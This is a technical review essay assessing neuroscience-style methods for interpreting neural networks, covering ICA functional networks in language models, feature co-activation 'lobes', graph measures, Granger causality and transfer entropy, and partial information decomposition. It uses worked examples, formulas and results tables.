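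| Task | No mask | Random 15% | Ten networks (under 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Judging sentiment | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

The mismatch in size presumably makes the networks' relative effect look smaller, since a smaller random mask would have done even less harm. A mismatch in activity between the masked units is more worrying. The paper describes no rescaling of the units before ICA. Without rescaling, units whose activations vary widely tend to get the largest weights and so end up in the networks, and masking them removes far more of the signal than masking the same number of quiet units. A fair comparison would mask equally active units from outside the networks.

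The paper has no table of random-mask results for the two larger models, only an example in which ChatGLM3 still summarised a news article well with 15% of its units masked at random. Masking the ten networks reduced Qwen's accuracy to exactly zero on five of seven tasks. Several of these tasks have two possible answers, so a model that had lost only the relevant skill could still get about half of them right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that Qwen no longer gave usable answers. Similarly, ChatGLM3's summary became an endless string of numbers with one network masked, and a garbled mixture of English and Chinese with another. But when the largest of the ten was masked, with 4,016 of the model's 114,688 units, the summary was still mostly accurate. Some of these units are clearly essential for writing coherent text, but these results don't show that any network has a particular function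 such as arithmetic or grammar.

In the reverse experiment, Liu and colleagues masked every unit outside the networks. With only the units from 128 networks, about 9% of the total, GPT-2 still sorted 84.6% of news articles correctly. They conclude that roughly a tenth of a model's units is enough for acceptable performance. However, they did not compare their method with other ways of choosing a tenth of the units, and some of the scores make the method look better than it is. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, Qwen and ChatGLM3 both scored exactly 69.13% with 64, 128, 256 and 512 networks. Both models probably called every sentence grammatical, since two different models are unlikely to match so exactly through skill.

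### Pruning models and tracing their origins

If the networks contain the units that matter, developers should be able to make a model smaller by deleting units outside them. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this on two seven-billion-parameter models in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*. They rescaled each unit to the same variance, to address the concern about highly active units, and ran spatial ICA on one layer at a time. Because network membership varied between samples, they split 3,200 samples into groups of 40, extracted 128 networks from each group and kept every unit that appeared in any of them. This produced more than 10,000 networks per layer, whereas the brain has a few stable systems.

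The damage from pruning was measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Pruning 20% of the Vicuna model using ICA raised perplexity from 11.3 to 16.4. FLAP, an existing method that ranks units by how much their activity fluctuates, raised it to 16.7. With a correction that FLAP normally applies after pruning, ICA scored 15.8 and FLAP 16.3. At 30%, FLAP with the correction did better than ICA on both models (21.5 versus 24.1 on Vicuna). Since a simple measure of fluctuation does about as well, the grouping into networks probably doesn't explain much of the result. There was no comparison with random pruning, which would have shown how much either method helps.

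The group next used functional networks to try to detect copied models, such as an open model that a company has altered and presented as its own. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on the same ten texts and uses ICA to extract 64 networks from each model. For every network, it averages the activity of the network's units at each token. It then computes the rank correlation between every network of one model and every network of the other, averages each correlation over the texts, and takes the highest of the 4,096 averages as the score.

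| Compared models | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | Fine-tuned copy | 0.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma-7B | Same base, 700 billion tokens of further training | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family, different size | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | Unrelated | 0.38 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | Same architecture, trained separately | 0.30 |

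The method clearly separates closely related models from unrelated ones. It works even for copies from which the researchers had pruned half the parameters, and for models that other developers had built by adding layers to an existing one. Distant relatives score only slightly higher than unrelated models, and Liu and colleagues describe the score as an indicator, not a firm yes or no. The score is also the highest of thousands of correlations, which inflates it for unrelated models. With ten networks instead of 64, the unrelated pair Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B scored only 0.20.

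These scores carry little information about what the networks do. LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma still scored 0.74 when the input was random tokens, so the shared activity can't depend on the models understanding the text. A simpler explanation is that Llemma started from LLaMA2's weights, so the same units still respond in similar ways. Applying the positions of LLaMA2's networks to Llemma gave an average correlation of 0.60, but applying them to OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture but was trained separately, gave 0.005. This makes the method well suited to detecting copied models, but it also means that the networks' positions are specific to a training run, whereas the brain's default mode network appears in much the same place from one person to the next.

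Pruning requires only knowing which units damage the model when removed, and copy detection requires only activity that persists after fine-tuning, so both could work even if the networks had no functions. To show that a network has a function, a researcher would have to silence it and find that this impairs one ability but spares others in the same model.

### Features that occur together

ICA on a model's units also runs into superposition, since a unit that takes part in many features may belong to many networks. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, avoid this by grouping SAE features instead. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of up to 256 tokens. For each pair of features, they counted how often both were active in the same block. Of the several measures they tried,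 the phi coefficient worked best:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁. m₀. m.₁ m.₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, m₀₀ the number with neither, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers with only one. The denominator uses the total numbers of blocks with and without each feature. If two features each occur in 100 of 1,000 blocks, they would share about 10 by chance, which gives φ ≈ 0. If they share 60 blocks, φ is about 0.56.

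A clustering algorithm then divided the features into as many groups as the researchers asked for. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and maths and the other on English. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. Li and colleagues call the groups "lobes", but say their analogies with the brain are playful and "not meant to be precise".

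The groups are called lobes because features in the same group also tend to point in similar directions, much as neighbouring brain regions often do related work. The grouping used no information about direction, so the method did not build in this similarity. In one test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's lobe from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did with random directions. In the other, grouping the features by direction gave clusters that agreed with the lobes 954 standard deviations more than shuffled labels did. These results rule out chance, but with thousands of features, even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from zero.

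Features with similar directions can be expected to respond often to the same text, because an SAE feature tends to be active when the model's activation points roughly in its direction. The lobes are best understood as a map of broad topics. Li and colleagues didn't remove or amplify a lobe, so we don't yet know whether the model uses one as a unit.

### Graphs of a model's parts

Neuroscientists also describe the brain as a graph, with regions as nodes and shared activity as links. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to the units of language models. It reports that the pattern of links predicts how well a model handles language, and that some highly connected "hub" units and a stable overall pattern appear whatever the input.

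Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, asked whether groups within such a graph correspond to human mental faculties. They pruned three models of the Llama 2 generation to find which parts, or modules, mattered for which data sets, and linked the data sets to the skills they require. A standard algorithm found communities, meaning groups of nodes with many links among themselves. The communities of modules had distinct mixtures of skills, but the communities of skills didn't match categories such as memory, language or social cognition.

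They then fine-tuned the modules that the graph linked to a set of skills, a random selection that this time was equally large, or all the modules. The linked modules changed most during training, but training them gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training the random ones, and training all the modules worked best. Bhandari and colleagues compare this with the brains of birds and small mammals, in which they say abilities depend heavily on exchange between regions. The result supports the more modest conclusion that knowing a module's community didn't help to choose where to train. A module could still be specialised in the finished model, because the best place to train a skill need not be where the model already performs it.

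A more ambitious claim concerns "small-world" graphs, in which a node's neighbours tend to be linked to one another and a few steps connect any two nodes. Some brain studies associate stronger small-world structure with higher intelligence. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, looked for the same association in language models, using attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, as nodes. They recorded each head's activity on 400 reasoning questions and linked the most similar quarter of all pairs. Their index is

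SWI = (C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand)

C is the average share of a head's neighbours that are linked to each other. E is the average of 1 divided by the number of steps between two heads. The other two values come from randomly rewired graphs in which every head keeps its number of links, so such a random graph would have an index of 1.

Across six models, those with a higher small-world index predicted the correct answers better, without exception. But the index also rose with model size, from 0.92 for the smallest model (one billion parameters) to 1.82 for the largest (14 billion), so this comparison can't separate the effect of structure from that of size. Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through seven stages of training, during which its size stayed the same. On the easier questions, its index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 as its predictions improved. This is better evidence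 that structure matters, although anything else that grows steadily during training would show the same correlation. Calling this small-world structure is also odd, since the index stayed below 1 until the final stage.

Huang and colleagues then used pruning to test whether the graph identifies important heads. In one model, the heads that most affected its answers tended to have their links concentrated within their own community. The researchers therefore pruned such heads less, along with layers that contained many of them. When they used SparseGPT, a standard pruning method, to remove 70% of the weights from Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 20.1 (lower is better), compared with 30.1 when every part lost the same share. However, protecting individual heads without adjusting the layers gave a perplexity of about 40. With both SparseGPT and a second pruning method, this was worse than treating all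 heads alike. If those heads were important because of their place in the graph, protecting them should have helped on its own.

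## What does Granger causality measure, and what does it assume?

Links based on similar activity, like those between attention heads in Huang and colleagues' work, have no direction because similarity is symmetric. Granger causality uses timing to supply a direction. The mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested in 1956 that one signal influences another if knowing the first improves predictions of the second. In the 1960s, the economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a statistical test, which neuroscientists later adopted for recordings ranging from single neurons to whole brains.

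### Predicting a signal twice

To test whether signal x influences signal y, a researcher fits two regressions. The restricted regression predicts y from its own past, and the full regression adds the past of x:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + aₚy(t−p) + e(t)

y(t) = a′₁y(t−1) + … + a′ₚy(t−p) + b₁x(t−1) + … + bₚx(t−p) + e′(t)

Here p is the number of past time steps, or lags, and e and e′ are the prediction errors. The measure compares their variances, known as residual variances:

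F = ln(var(e) / var(e′))

If x's past does not improve the prediction of y, the two variances are equal and F is 0. An F of 0.2 means that including x's past reduces the error variance by about 18%, and an F of 1 means a reduction of 63%. Both regressions include y's past, so F excludes any predictive information that y's past already contains.

In a finite recording, extra terms nearly always reduce the error a little, so F needs a significance test. If x has no influence, F multiplied by the number of time points approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each added coefficient. With one added coefficient and 10,000 time points, any F above about 0.0004 is significant at the 5% level. Researchers can collect almost unlimited activations from a model, so a statistically significant influence may still be very weak.

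Another way to set the threshold is to shuffle the data. In *Granger Causality*, Ding, Chen and Bressler rearranged the order of trials separately for each electrode, which preserves each signal's rhythm but breaks any link between signals recorded at the same moment. They repeated this 500 times and accepted only values exceeded in fewer than 1% of the shuffled data sets.

If x influences z and z influences y, the ordinary test will usually show x influencing y, whether or not there is also a direct link. The conditional version, which Jonas and Kording used on the microprocessor, adds the past of z to both regressions, so the past of x has to improve the prediction of y beyond what the pasts of y and z already provide. In simulations by Ding, Chen and Bressler, the ordinary test gave nearly the same result with and without a direct link, while the conditional measure fell almost to zero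 when there was none.

They also used it on recordings from a monkey holding down a lever. The ordinary test showed an influence from the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, on a parietal region called 7a. After they conditioned on another region, 7b, the influence was no longer significant. This fits the anatomy, since known pathways run from the somatosensory cortex to 7a through 7b, but not directly. An influence on the motor cortex shrank but remained significant.

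Conditioning on many signals requires estimating many coefficients. A joint model of m signals with p lags has p × m² of them. With five lags, that is 1,125 coefficients for 15 electrodes and five million for 1,000 units.

### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, replaces prediction error with uncertainty:

T = H(y(t) | past of y) − H(y(t) | past of y and past of x)

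H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a value remains given the information after the vertical bar. T is therefore how much the past of x reduces the uncertainty about y that remains after accounting for y's own past. A conditional version also conditions both terms on the past of z.

The entropy of a Gaussian variable is ½ ln(2πe × variance). If all the signals are jointly Gaussian, subtracting the two entropies leaves half the logarithm of the ratio of residual variances, so the Granger causality F is twice the transfer entropy T. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved this for groups of signals as well as single ones in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*.

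The two measures can differ for other signals. If x is Gaussian noise with mean zero and y(t) is x(t−1)² plus noise, large positive and large negative values of x have the same effect on y. A linear regression detects no relation, so F is 0, but the transfer entropy is positive. Artificial networks contain many nonlinear relations, which is a reason to prefer transfer entropy for them. But estimating it requires the probability distribution of y given all the relevant past values, and the number of possible combinations of values grows very quickly with each added signal or lag. Barnett and colleagues warn that simply sorting the values into bins often gives the wrong answer, and that significance tests are harder for transfer entropy than for Granger causality.

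### A strong link between unconnected signals

Both measures can report a strong influence where there is none. Let z be a hidden source of random noise with variance 1 and no memory. Signal x receives z after one time step and signal y receives it after two, each with independent noise of variance 0.1:

x(t) = z(t−1) + noise

y(t) = z(t−2) + noise

The past of y doesn't help to predict y, so the restricted residual variance is 1.1. But x(t−1) is a noisy copy of z(t−2), the value that reaches y at time t, so including the past of x in the full regression reduces the residual variance to 1.1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.19. F is then ln(1.1/0.19), or about 1.75, far above the 0.2 typical of the recordings from real neurons described below. F is zero in the other direction, so the result looks like a one-way influence from x to y, even though holding x at a fixed value would not change y.

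Conditioning on z solves the problem, but it requires a recording of z. Once both regressions include the past of z, both have a residual variance of 0.1, so F is zero. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that the problem also occurs in tree-shaped networks, where transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produces many false links.

It may seem safest to condition on everything, but that can hide real influences. If two units carry identical information and both act on a third, neither adds anything once the other is in the regression, so the conditional measure is zero for both. A source that closely resembles its target is also hard to detect. With a single lag and y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·x(t−1) + e(t), the measure is

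F = ln(1 + b² var(x)(1 − ρ²) / var(e))

where ρ is the correlation between x and y at the same moment. If b and both variances equal 1, F is 0.69 when ρ is 0 but only 0.09 when ρ is 0.95, although x acts on y with the same weight. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) shows that this penalty carries over to transfer entropy when the signals are jointly Gaussian. Many units in a trained network have similar activations, so a missing link may just reflect redundancy.

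### What the method assumes

The hidden driver violates one of five assumptions behind any causal reading of the result.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| A cause precedes its effect by at least one time step | A faster influence appears as a simultaneous correlation, which has no direction |
| The signals are stationary, meaning that their statistics and relations stay the same over time | One set of coefficients has to describe several different relations, and shared trends can look like influence |
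| Samples are frequent enough | Links can vanish: recording only every second step in the example reduces F from 1.75 to 0 |
| The signals are partly unpredictable | F becomes infinite or undefined |
| The analysis includes every common driver | Unconnected signals appear to influence each other |

Unpredictability matters most for artificial networks. Without noise in x and y, y(t) in the example is exactly x(t−1), so the full regression's residual variance is zero and F is infinite. Conditioning on z no longer helps, because both regressions then predict y perfectly and F is the logarithm of 0/0. Adding noise of variance 0.001 makes F finite, but the false link still has an F of about 6.2, and this value rises as the noise shrinks.

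The regression version also assumes that the relations are roughly linear and that the chosen lags reach back far enough.

### The dispute over Granger causality in neuroscience

Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis*, raised two objections to how neuroscientists use the method, one of them statistical. Even if x and y together follow a model with three lags, a model of y alone generally needs infinitely many. A restricted regression with three lags therefore leaves too much error and biases F, while adding lags makes the estimate less stable. Stokes had shown in his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, that estimates for particular frequencies could be negative, which is impossible for the true value.

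Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that researchers had long known about this problem and had already solved it by fitting only the full model and calculating the restricted residual variance from the full model's coefficients. When they applied this method to 10,000 simulations of one of Stokes and Purdon's examples, none of the estimates was negative, and the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared. In *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (2017), Stokes and Purdon accepted the solution and regretted having missed the earlier papers, but pointed out that many analysts still fit two separate models.

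The other objection was that F does not depend on the receiver's own dynamics. For example, let x be random noise with variance 1, and let

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + x(t−1) + e(t)

where e also has variance 1. The full residual variance is 1 and the restricted one is 2, so F is ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the value of a. But if a is 0.9 instead of 0, y carries much of each disturbance forward and its variance is more than five times as large. A neuroscientist who wants to know why y fluctuates so strongly will learn nothing about this from F.

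Barnett and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics. They answer that Granger causality measures the flow of information, not the mechanism behind it, and that a researcher who wants the mechanism should use a method such as dynamic causal modelling, which compares explicit hypotheses about the circuit. Stokes and Purdon doubt that people will keep information flow and mechanism separate in practice. They also complain that many papers don't publish the fitted model, which they think is needed to interpret the result. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, call that view a misunderstanding, because the regression is only a way to approximate transfer entropy and isn't meant to describe the circuit. A separate reply, *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, attributes some of the confusion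 to the unfortunate name "causality".

Barnett and colleagues are right about what Granger causality measures, but Stokes and Purdon's warning is more useful to people who study artificial networks, because they usually want to know the mechanism. Even the 2009 paper on transfer entropy says that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causes unambiguously.

### A rhythmic circuit in the crab

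Neuroscientists rarely know a circuit's wiring well enough to check a Granger analysis against it. One exception is the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that controls part of a crab's stomach. Three kinds of neuron, called PD, LP and PY, fire repeatedly in that order. All the chemical synapses between them are inhibitory, and PY has no synapse onto PD.

Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, analysed recordings from four crabs and in all four found a circle of influence from PD to LP to PY and back to PD. The first two links correspond to real synapses, but the link from PY to PD does not. An indirect route through LP is unlikely to explain that link, because they chose a 400-millisecond window of past activity, which they judged too short to detect such a route. The circle also omits three real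 synapses, including the one from PD to PY.

They argue that the false link arises because PD belongs to a pacemaker that generates its own rhythm. PD always fires at a predictable interval after PY, so PY's activity helps predict it, just as a rooster's crow helps predict the sunrise. To test this, they simulated three neurons with the same pattern of connections but irregular firing, and the false link disappeared. The real link from PD to PY in the simulation narrowly missed significance (P = 0.06).

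They also examined 84 simulated versions of the rhythmic circuit, none with a synapse from PY to PD. F for this false link averaged 0.22 in the versions with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in those with an abnormal one. For the five real synapses, F was unrelated to synaptic strength. Kispersky and colleagues suggest that F combines the strength of a synapse with the excitability of the receiving neuron. This is compatible with the finding that the receiver's dynamics don't affect F, because that finding comes from linear systems. In a real neuron, how much an input changes the firing depends on nonlinear properties of the cell.

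A longer window would not easily have fixed this, because once it covers a whole cycle, each neuron's own past predicts its activity so well that the other neurons add nothing. A better estimator may help. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* describes a method that works directly with spike times and reports that it correctly recovered the connections in a simulation of the pyloric circuit. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small simulated circuit in which every relevant neuron was available to the analysis.

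### What could count as time in an artificial network?

Brain recordings are already ordered in time, but in an artificial network the researcher has to choose an ordering to use as time, and there are four obvious candidates.

| Time axis | The "past" of a signal | Where more data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent steps | Activations at earlier steps of the same run | Longer runs and more inputs |
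| Training steps | Responses or weights in earlier versions of the network | More training runs |
| Token positions | Activations at earlier tokens of the text | More text |
| Layers | Activations in earlier layers | More inputs |

When a trained network runs, the input drives all its units, and its effects reach them after different delays, as in the example with z. The researcher knows this input, and *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) describes how to include a known outside input, with its own lags, in the regressions. But in a deterministic network, the complete input and the starting state fix every activation, so a model that made full use of the input would leave no error for any unit to reduce. A linear model does leave some error, but it comes from the network's nonlinearity, not from noise. Two units with similar nonlinear responses can therefore help predict each other even if they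 are not connected.

**Recurrent steps** come closest to meeting the method's assumptions. A unit's activation depends on activations at the previous step, and a researcher who records every step has sampled often enough. If a recurrent network is linear and stable, each unit receives its own noise, and the regressions include all the units, the conditional measure is zero exactly where the connection weight is zero. But most recurrent networks are nonlinear and have no such noise, so predictability remains a problem. Stationarity can also fail, for instance if activity changes rapidly after a stimulus and then settles. A network that settles into a regular rhythm can lead to the same error as the crab circuit. Because the weights are already available, the analysis is useful mainly for estimating how much information passes along a connection during a particular task.

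**Training steps** have a real order and some randomness, because training usually draws its examples at random. One could record two units' responses to a fixed set of images during training and test whether changes in one precede changes in the other. But networks change quickly at first and slowly later, so the signals are far from stationary, and two units that both improve will share a trend. Each update also changes most of the weights at once in response to the same error, which acts as a common driver. Saved versions of the network may be thousands of updates apart, too sparse to show which change came first. Repeating the training from another random start gives more data, but unit 5 in one run need not correspond to unit 5 in another. Even a sound result would describe how the network learned, and would not directly explain how the finished network computes.

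**Token positions** look like a natural choice for language models. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) describes a transformer as a nonlinear, time-varying autoregression (a model that predicts the next item from earlier ones) and equates next-token prediction with Granger inference. This comparison is about predicting tokens from earlier tokens. Using the activations of two units as the signals raises further problems.

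The text itself easily creates false links. If one unit responds to "New" and another to "York", the first will help to predict the second, simply because the words often occur in that order. Time order also fails. At any one position, a unit in layer 5 can affect a unit in layer 8 through the residual stream, and the regressions miss this because it involves no delay between tokens. In the other direction, a unit in layer 8 can't affect a unit in layer 5 at a later token of a fixed text, but the analysis may still report such a link. (When a model writes its own text, layer 8 can affect layer 5 at later tokens by changing which word comes next.)

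Attention can draw directly on a name from 2,000 tokens earlier, which a regression with 20 lags would miss. Which earlier tokens matter also depends on the content, so the same lag can be crucial in one sentence and irrelevant in the next. This violates the stationarity assumption, because no single coefficient for "five tokens ago" describes what the model does.

**Layers** give the right order of computation within one pass through the network, but each layer's activations are a deterministic function of activations at earlier layers, including those at other token positions when the model uses attention. A regression that captured this function would have no residual variance, so F would be infinite or undefined. The layers also have different weights, so the relation between layers 3 and 4 may differ from the one between layers 20 and 21. Using layers as time steps gives only 12 steps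 in GPT-2 Small and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Granger causality can be estimated across a small number of layers if there are many trials. Ding, Chen and Bressler point out that each trial then needs only one more time step than the number of lags. A researcher could treat thousands of inputs as trials and fit a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring layers, which would also avoid assuming that all layers behave alike. But an MLP unit exists in only one layer, so it has no past values to include in the restricted regression. Without them, the measure only reflects how well one unit's activation predicts another's. Entries of the residual stream do persist from layer to layer, but a high F between two of them could still come from a shared input that reaches one entry in layer 5 and the other in layer 8. To test whether the first entry affects the second, the researcher can change the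 first at layer 5 and rerun the later layers, which requires neither noise nor stationarity.

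## Has Granger causality or transfer entropy revealed how an artificial network works?

Most papers that combine Granger causality with neural networks use the network as a tool to find influences in outside data, which doesn't require explaining the network's own units. Tank and colleagues (2018), for example, train a small network to predict each signal in a data set from the past of all the signals. A penalty pushes the weights from unhelpful signals to zero, and the signals that keep nonzero weights count as Granger causes. *Emergent Granger Causality* (2025) and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) belong to the same literature.

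No study so far appears to have used Granger causality or transfer entropy to work out how a trained network performs its task. Few researchers have applied these measures to a network's own units, though their results include some statistical patterns that help predict which parts of a network matter.

### Small circuits with known wiring

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested transfer entropy on networks of 16 neurons that are either on or off. Logic gates with two inputs, such as AND and OR, determine each neuron's next state. The circuits evolved in simulation over 10,000 generations, either to detect the direction of motion from two neighbouring light sensors or to locate a sound from the delay between two ears. Of 100 attempts at each task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a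 perfect sound locator.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami recorded every neuron for all possible inputs and calculated the transfer entropy between each pair of neurons. They then compared the results with a map of real influences they derived from the gates.

| Task | Share of real links found | Share of absent links reported | Correct links per circuit | False links per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | 69.8% | 6.4% | 13.1 | 15.2 |
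| Sound localization | 80.9% | 15.0% | 21.5 | 34.4 |

The rates of false links look low only because most possible links don't exist. Sixteen neurons have 256 possible links, counting those from a neuron to itself, but a typical motion detector has only about 19 real ones. With so few real links, even a low rate of false ones meant that 54% of the links reported for motion detectors were false, and 62% of those for sound locators.

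The conditions were better than in any brain recording. The neurons had no noise, none were missing from the data, and each state depended only on the one before, so a single lag was enough. Some of the false links ran opposite to the real flow of information. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami say periodic signals can cause this, which was also the problem in the crab's stomach circuit. They counted any transfer entropy above zero as a link. A higher threshold removes both false links and real ones. Conditioning on other neurons might have worked better, but they tested only the pairwise measure.

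The missed links have a different cause, which is that two inputs can together determine whether a neuron fires even though neither is informative alone. Suppose neuron Z fires at the next step if exactly one of X and Y fires now, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR), and X and Y each fire half the time, independently. If X fires, Z fires when Y is silent. If X is silent, Z fires when Y fires. Z fires half the time in both cases, so knowing X doesn't reduce the uncertainty about Z, and the transfer entropy from X to Z is zero. The same is true for Y.

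Transfer entropy misses less with other gates. The output of an AND gate has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the transfer entropy from each of the two inputs is 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits unaccounted for. Transfer entropy still detects the link from each input but gives a misleading measure of its strength.

The conditional measure can detect XOR, because X removes all remaining uncertainty about Z once Y is known. But the researcher has to condition on the right neuron. If Z fired whenever an odd number of ten neurons fired, detecting the influence of any one of them would require conditioning on the other nine together. An intervention doesn't require knowing which neurons to condition on, because flipping X flips Z whatever the other neurons do.

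A single ReLU unit can't hide an independent input as completely as XOR does, because raising the input can change the unit's activation in only one direction. Gated MLP layers can come closer because they multiply two signals, which would be the same operation as XOR if both signals took only the values 1 and −1. A path through several layers can also compute XOR.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

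Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, deals with such combinations explicitly. It splits the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, provide about a target Y into four parts. The redundant part R is available from either source, the unique parts U₁ and U₂ come from only one, and the synergistic part S requires both:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁

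I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂

Here I is mutual information, or how much knowing the sources reduces uncertainty about Y. With XOR, neither source alone gives any information about Y, so R, U₁ and U₂ are zero and the entire bit is synergy.

In *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021) used the decomposition to examine transfer entropy. Let Y be a unit's next activation, X₂ its own past and X₁ another unit's past. Transfer entropy is the information about Y from both pasts minus the information from X₂ alone, or (R + U₁ + U₂ + S) − (R + U₂) = U₁ + S. It therefore combines information that comes only from the other unit (U₁) with information that is available only when both pasts are known (S).

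In a simulated chaotic network, three neurons drive a group of 100, with no connections back. Transfer entropy correctly captured this pattern of influence, even though only three of the 100 were recorded. The decomposition also showed that the smaller group's influence on the larger one was synergistic.

They also trained recurrent networks, each with five hidden units, on a generalised form of XOR. Each input was a point from one of several clusters arranged in a circle, with alternate clusters in opposite classes. The network received the point at the first step and had to classify it ten steps later. With more clusters, all three kinds of information rose on average, but networks trained on the same task differed greatly in their ratio of synergistic to unique information. In networks where unique information dominated, some units could classify a large share of the inputs on their own,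 while networks with more synergy had no such units. Pakman and colleagues call the units that could do this "grandmother cells", after the hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.

This study comes closer than the others to describing how a trained network solves a task, because it distinguishes two strategies for the same problem. Pakman and colleagues supported the distinction by plotting which inputs each unit responded to, but didn't test it by intervention in their main experiments. Removing a grandmother cell should ruin the network's answers for the inputs that cell handles, while removing a unit from a synergistic network should make its answers somewhat worse for many inputs.

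The four parts also depend on a choice of definition, because there are only three equations for four unknowns and researchers have to define one part separately. The proposed definitions can give completely different results. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses and Y is the pair of results. Under the definition that Pakman and colleagues use, each toss provides 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy. Williams and Beer's original definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, because it compares how much each source reveals, regardless of whether they reveal the same thing.

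### Predicting the effect of an intervention

An observational measure could still be useful if it told researchers where to intervene. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested this with a measure that they had developed themselves. Unlike transfer entropy, it doesn't need a time series. For a chosen variable M, such as the correct answer, the flow through a unit V is

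F(V) = max I(M; V | V′)

where V′ can be any set of other units in the same layer. The measure takes the maximum so that it also counts a unit that is informative only in combination with others, as in XOR. For a connection, Venkatesh and colleagues multiply the sending unit's flow by the size of the connection's weight.

Their networks had learned a bias along with their task. One network used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the researchers had selected the data so that men more often had high incomes. They measured how much information about the correct answer flowed through each connection, and how much about the person's sex. They then removed one connection at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and bias fell. For each setup, they repeated this in 100 networks with different random starts. A positive correlation in the table means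 that removing connections with more flow caused a larger fall.

| Data and network | Quantity | First layer tested | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 3 hidden units | Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| | Bias | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Census, 3 hidden units | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| | Bias | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Census, 6 hidden units | Accuracy | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| | Bias | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, 30 hidden units | Accuracy | 0.12 | −0.03 |
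| | Bias | 0.04 | −0.12 |

The measure predicted the effects of cutting connections moderately well in the early layers of the smaller networks, but hardly at all in the largest network, which is still tiny by modern standards. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection matters too little in a larger network. They attribute the weak results for the last layers to the two output units carrying the same information, so that cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact. The correlations also include the effect of the weights, since removing a large weight tends to have a large effect. Testing how well weight size alone predicts the effects would show how much the information measure adds.

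Other results suggest that measuring information flow does contribute something. When Venkatesh and colleagues gradually weakened the parts with the most information flow about the protected attribute relative to flow about the correct answer, bias in the artificial data fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy fell by 2. In one of the census networks, choosing parts at random gave a worse trade-off between bias and accuracy. They conclude that information flow can suggest targets for intervention, which is fair for networks of this size.

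They also give two examples in which it can't. A unit may carry a lot of information about a person's sex, but if all its outgoing weights are zero, removing it changes nothing. Another unit may carry no information about M but control whether M gets through. For example, if a ReLU unit receives the sum of M, which is 0 or 1, and an independent signal W, it outputs zero whenever W is below −1. Removing W would change how the output depends on M, although the flow of M through W is zero.

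### Transfer entropy between layers

Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), in *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, measured transfer entropy between neighbouring layers during training. They reduced each activation to 0 or 1 and treated the sequence of training examples as the time axis. Transfer entropy was highest in the last layers and fell within each pass through the data and from one pass to the next. They interpret the decline as the network first fitting the data and then discarding irrelevant detail.

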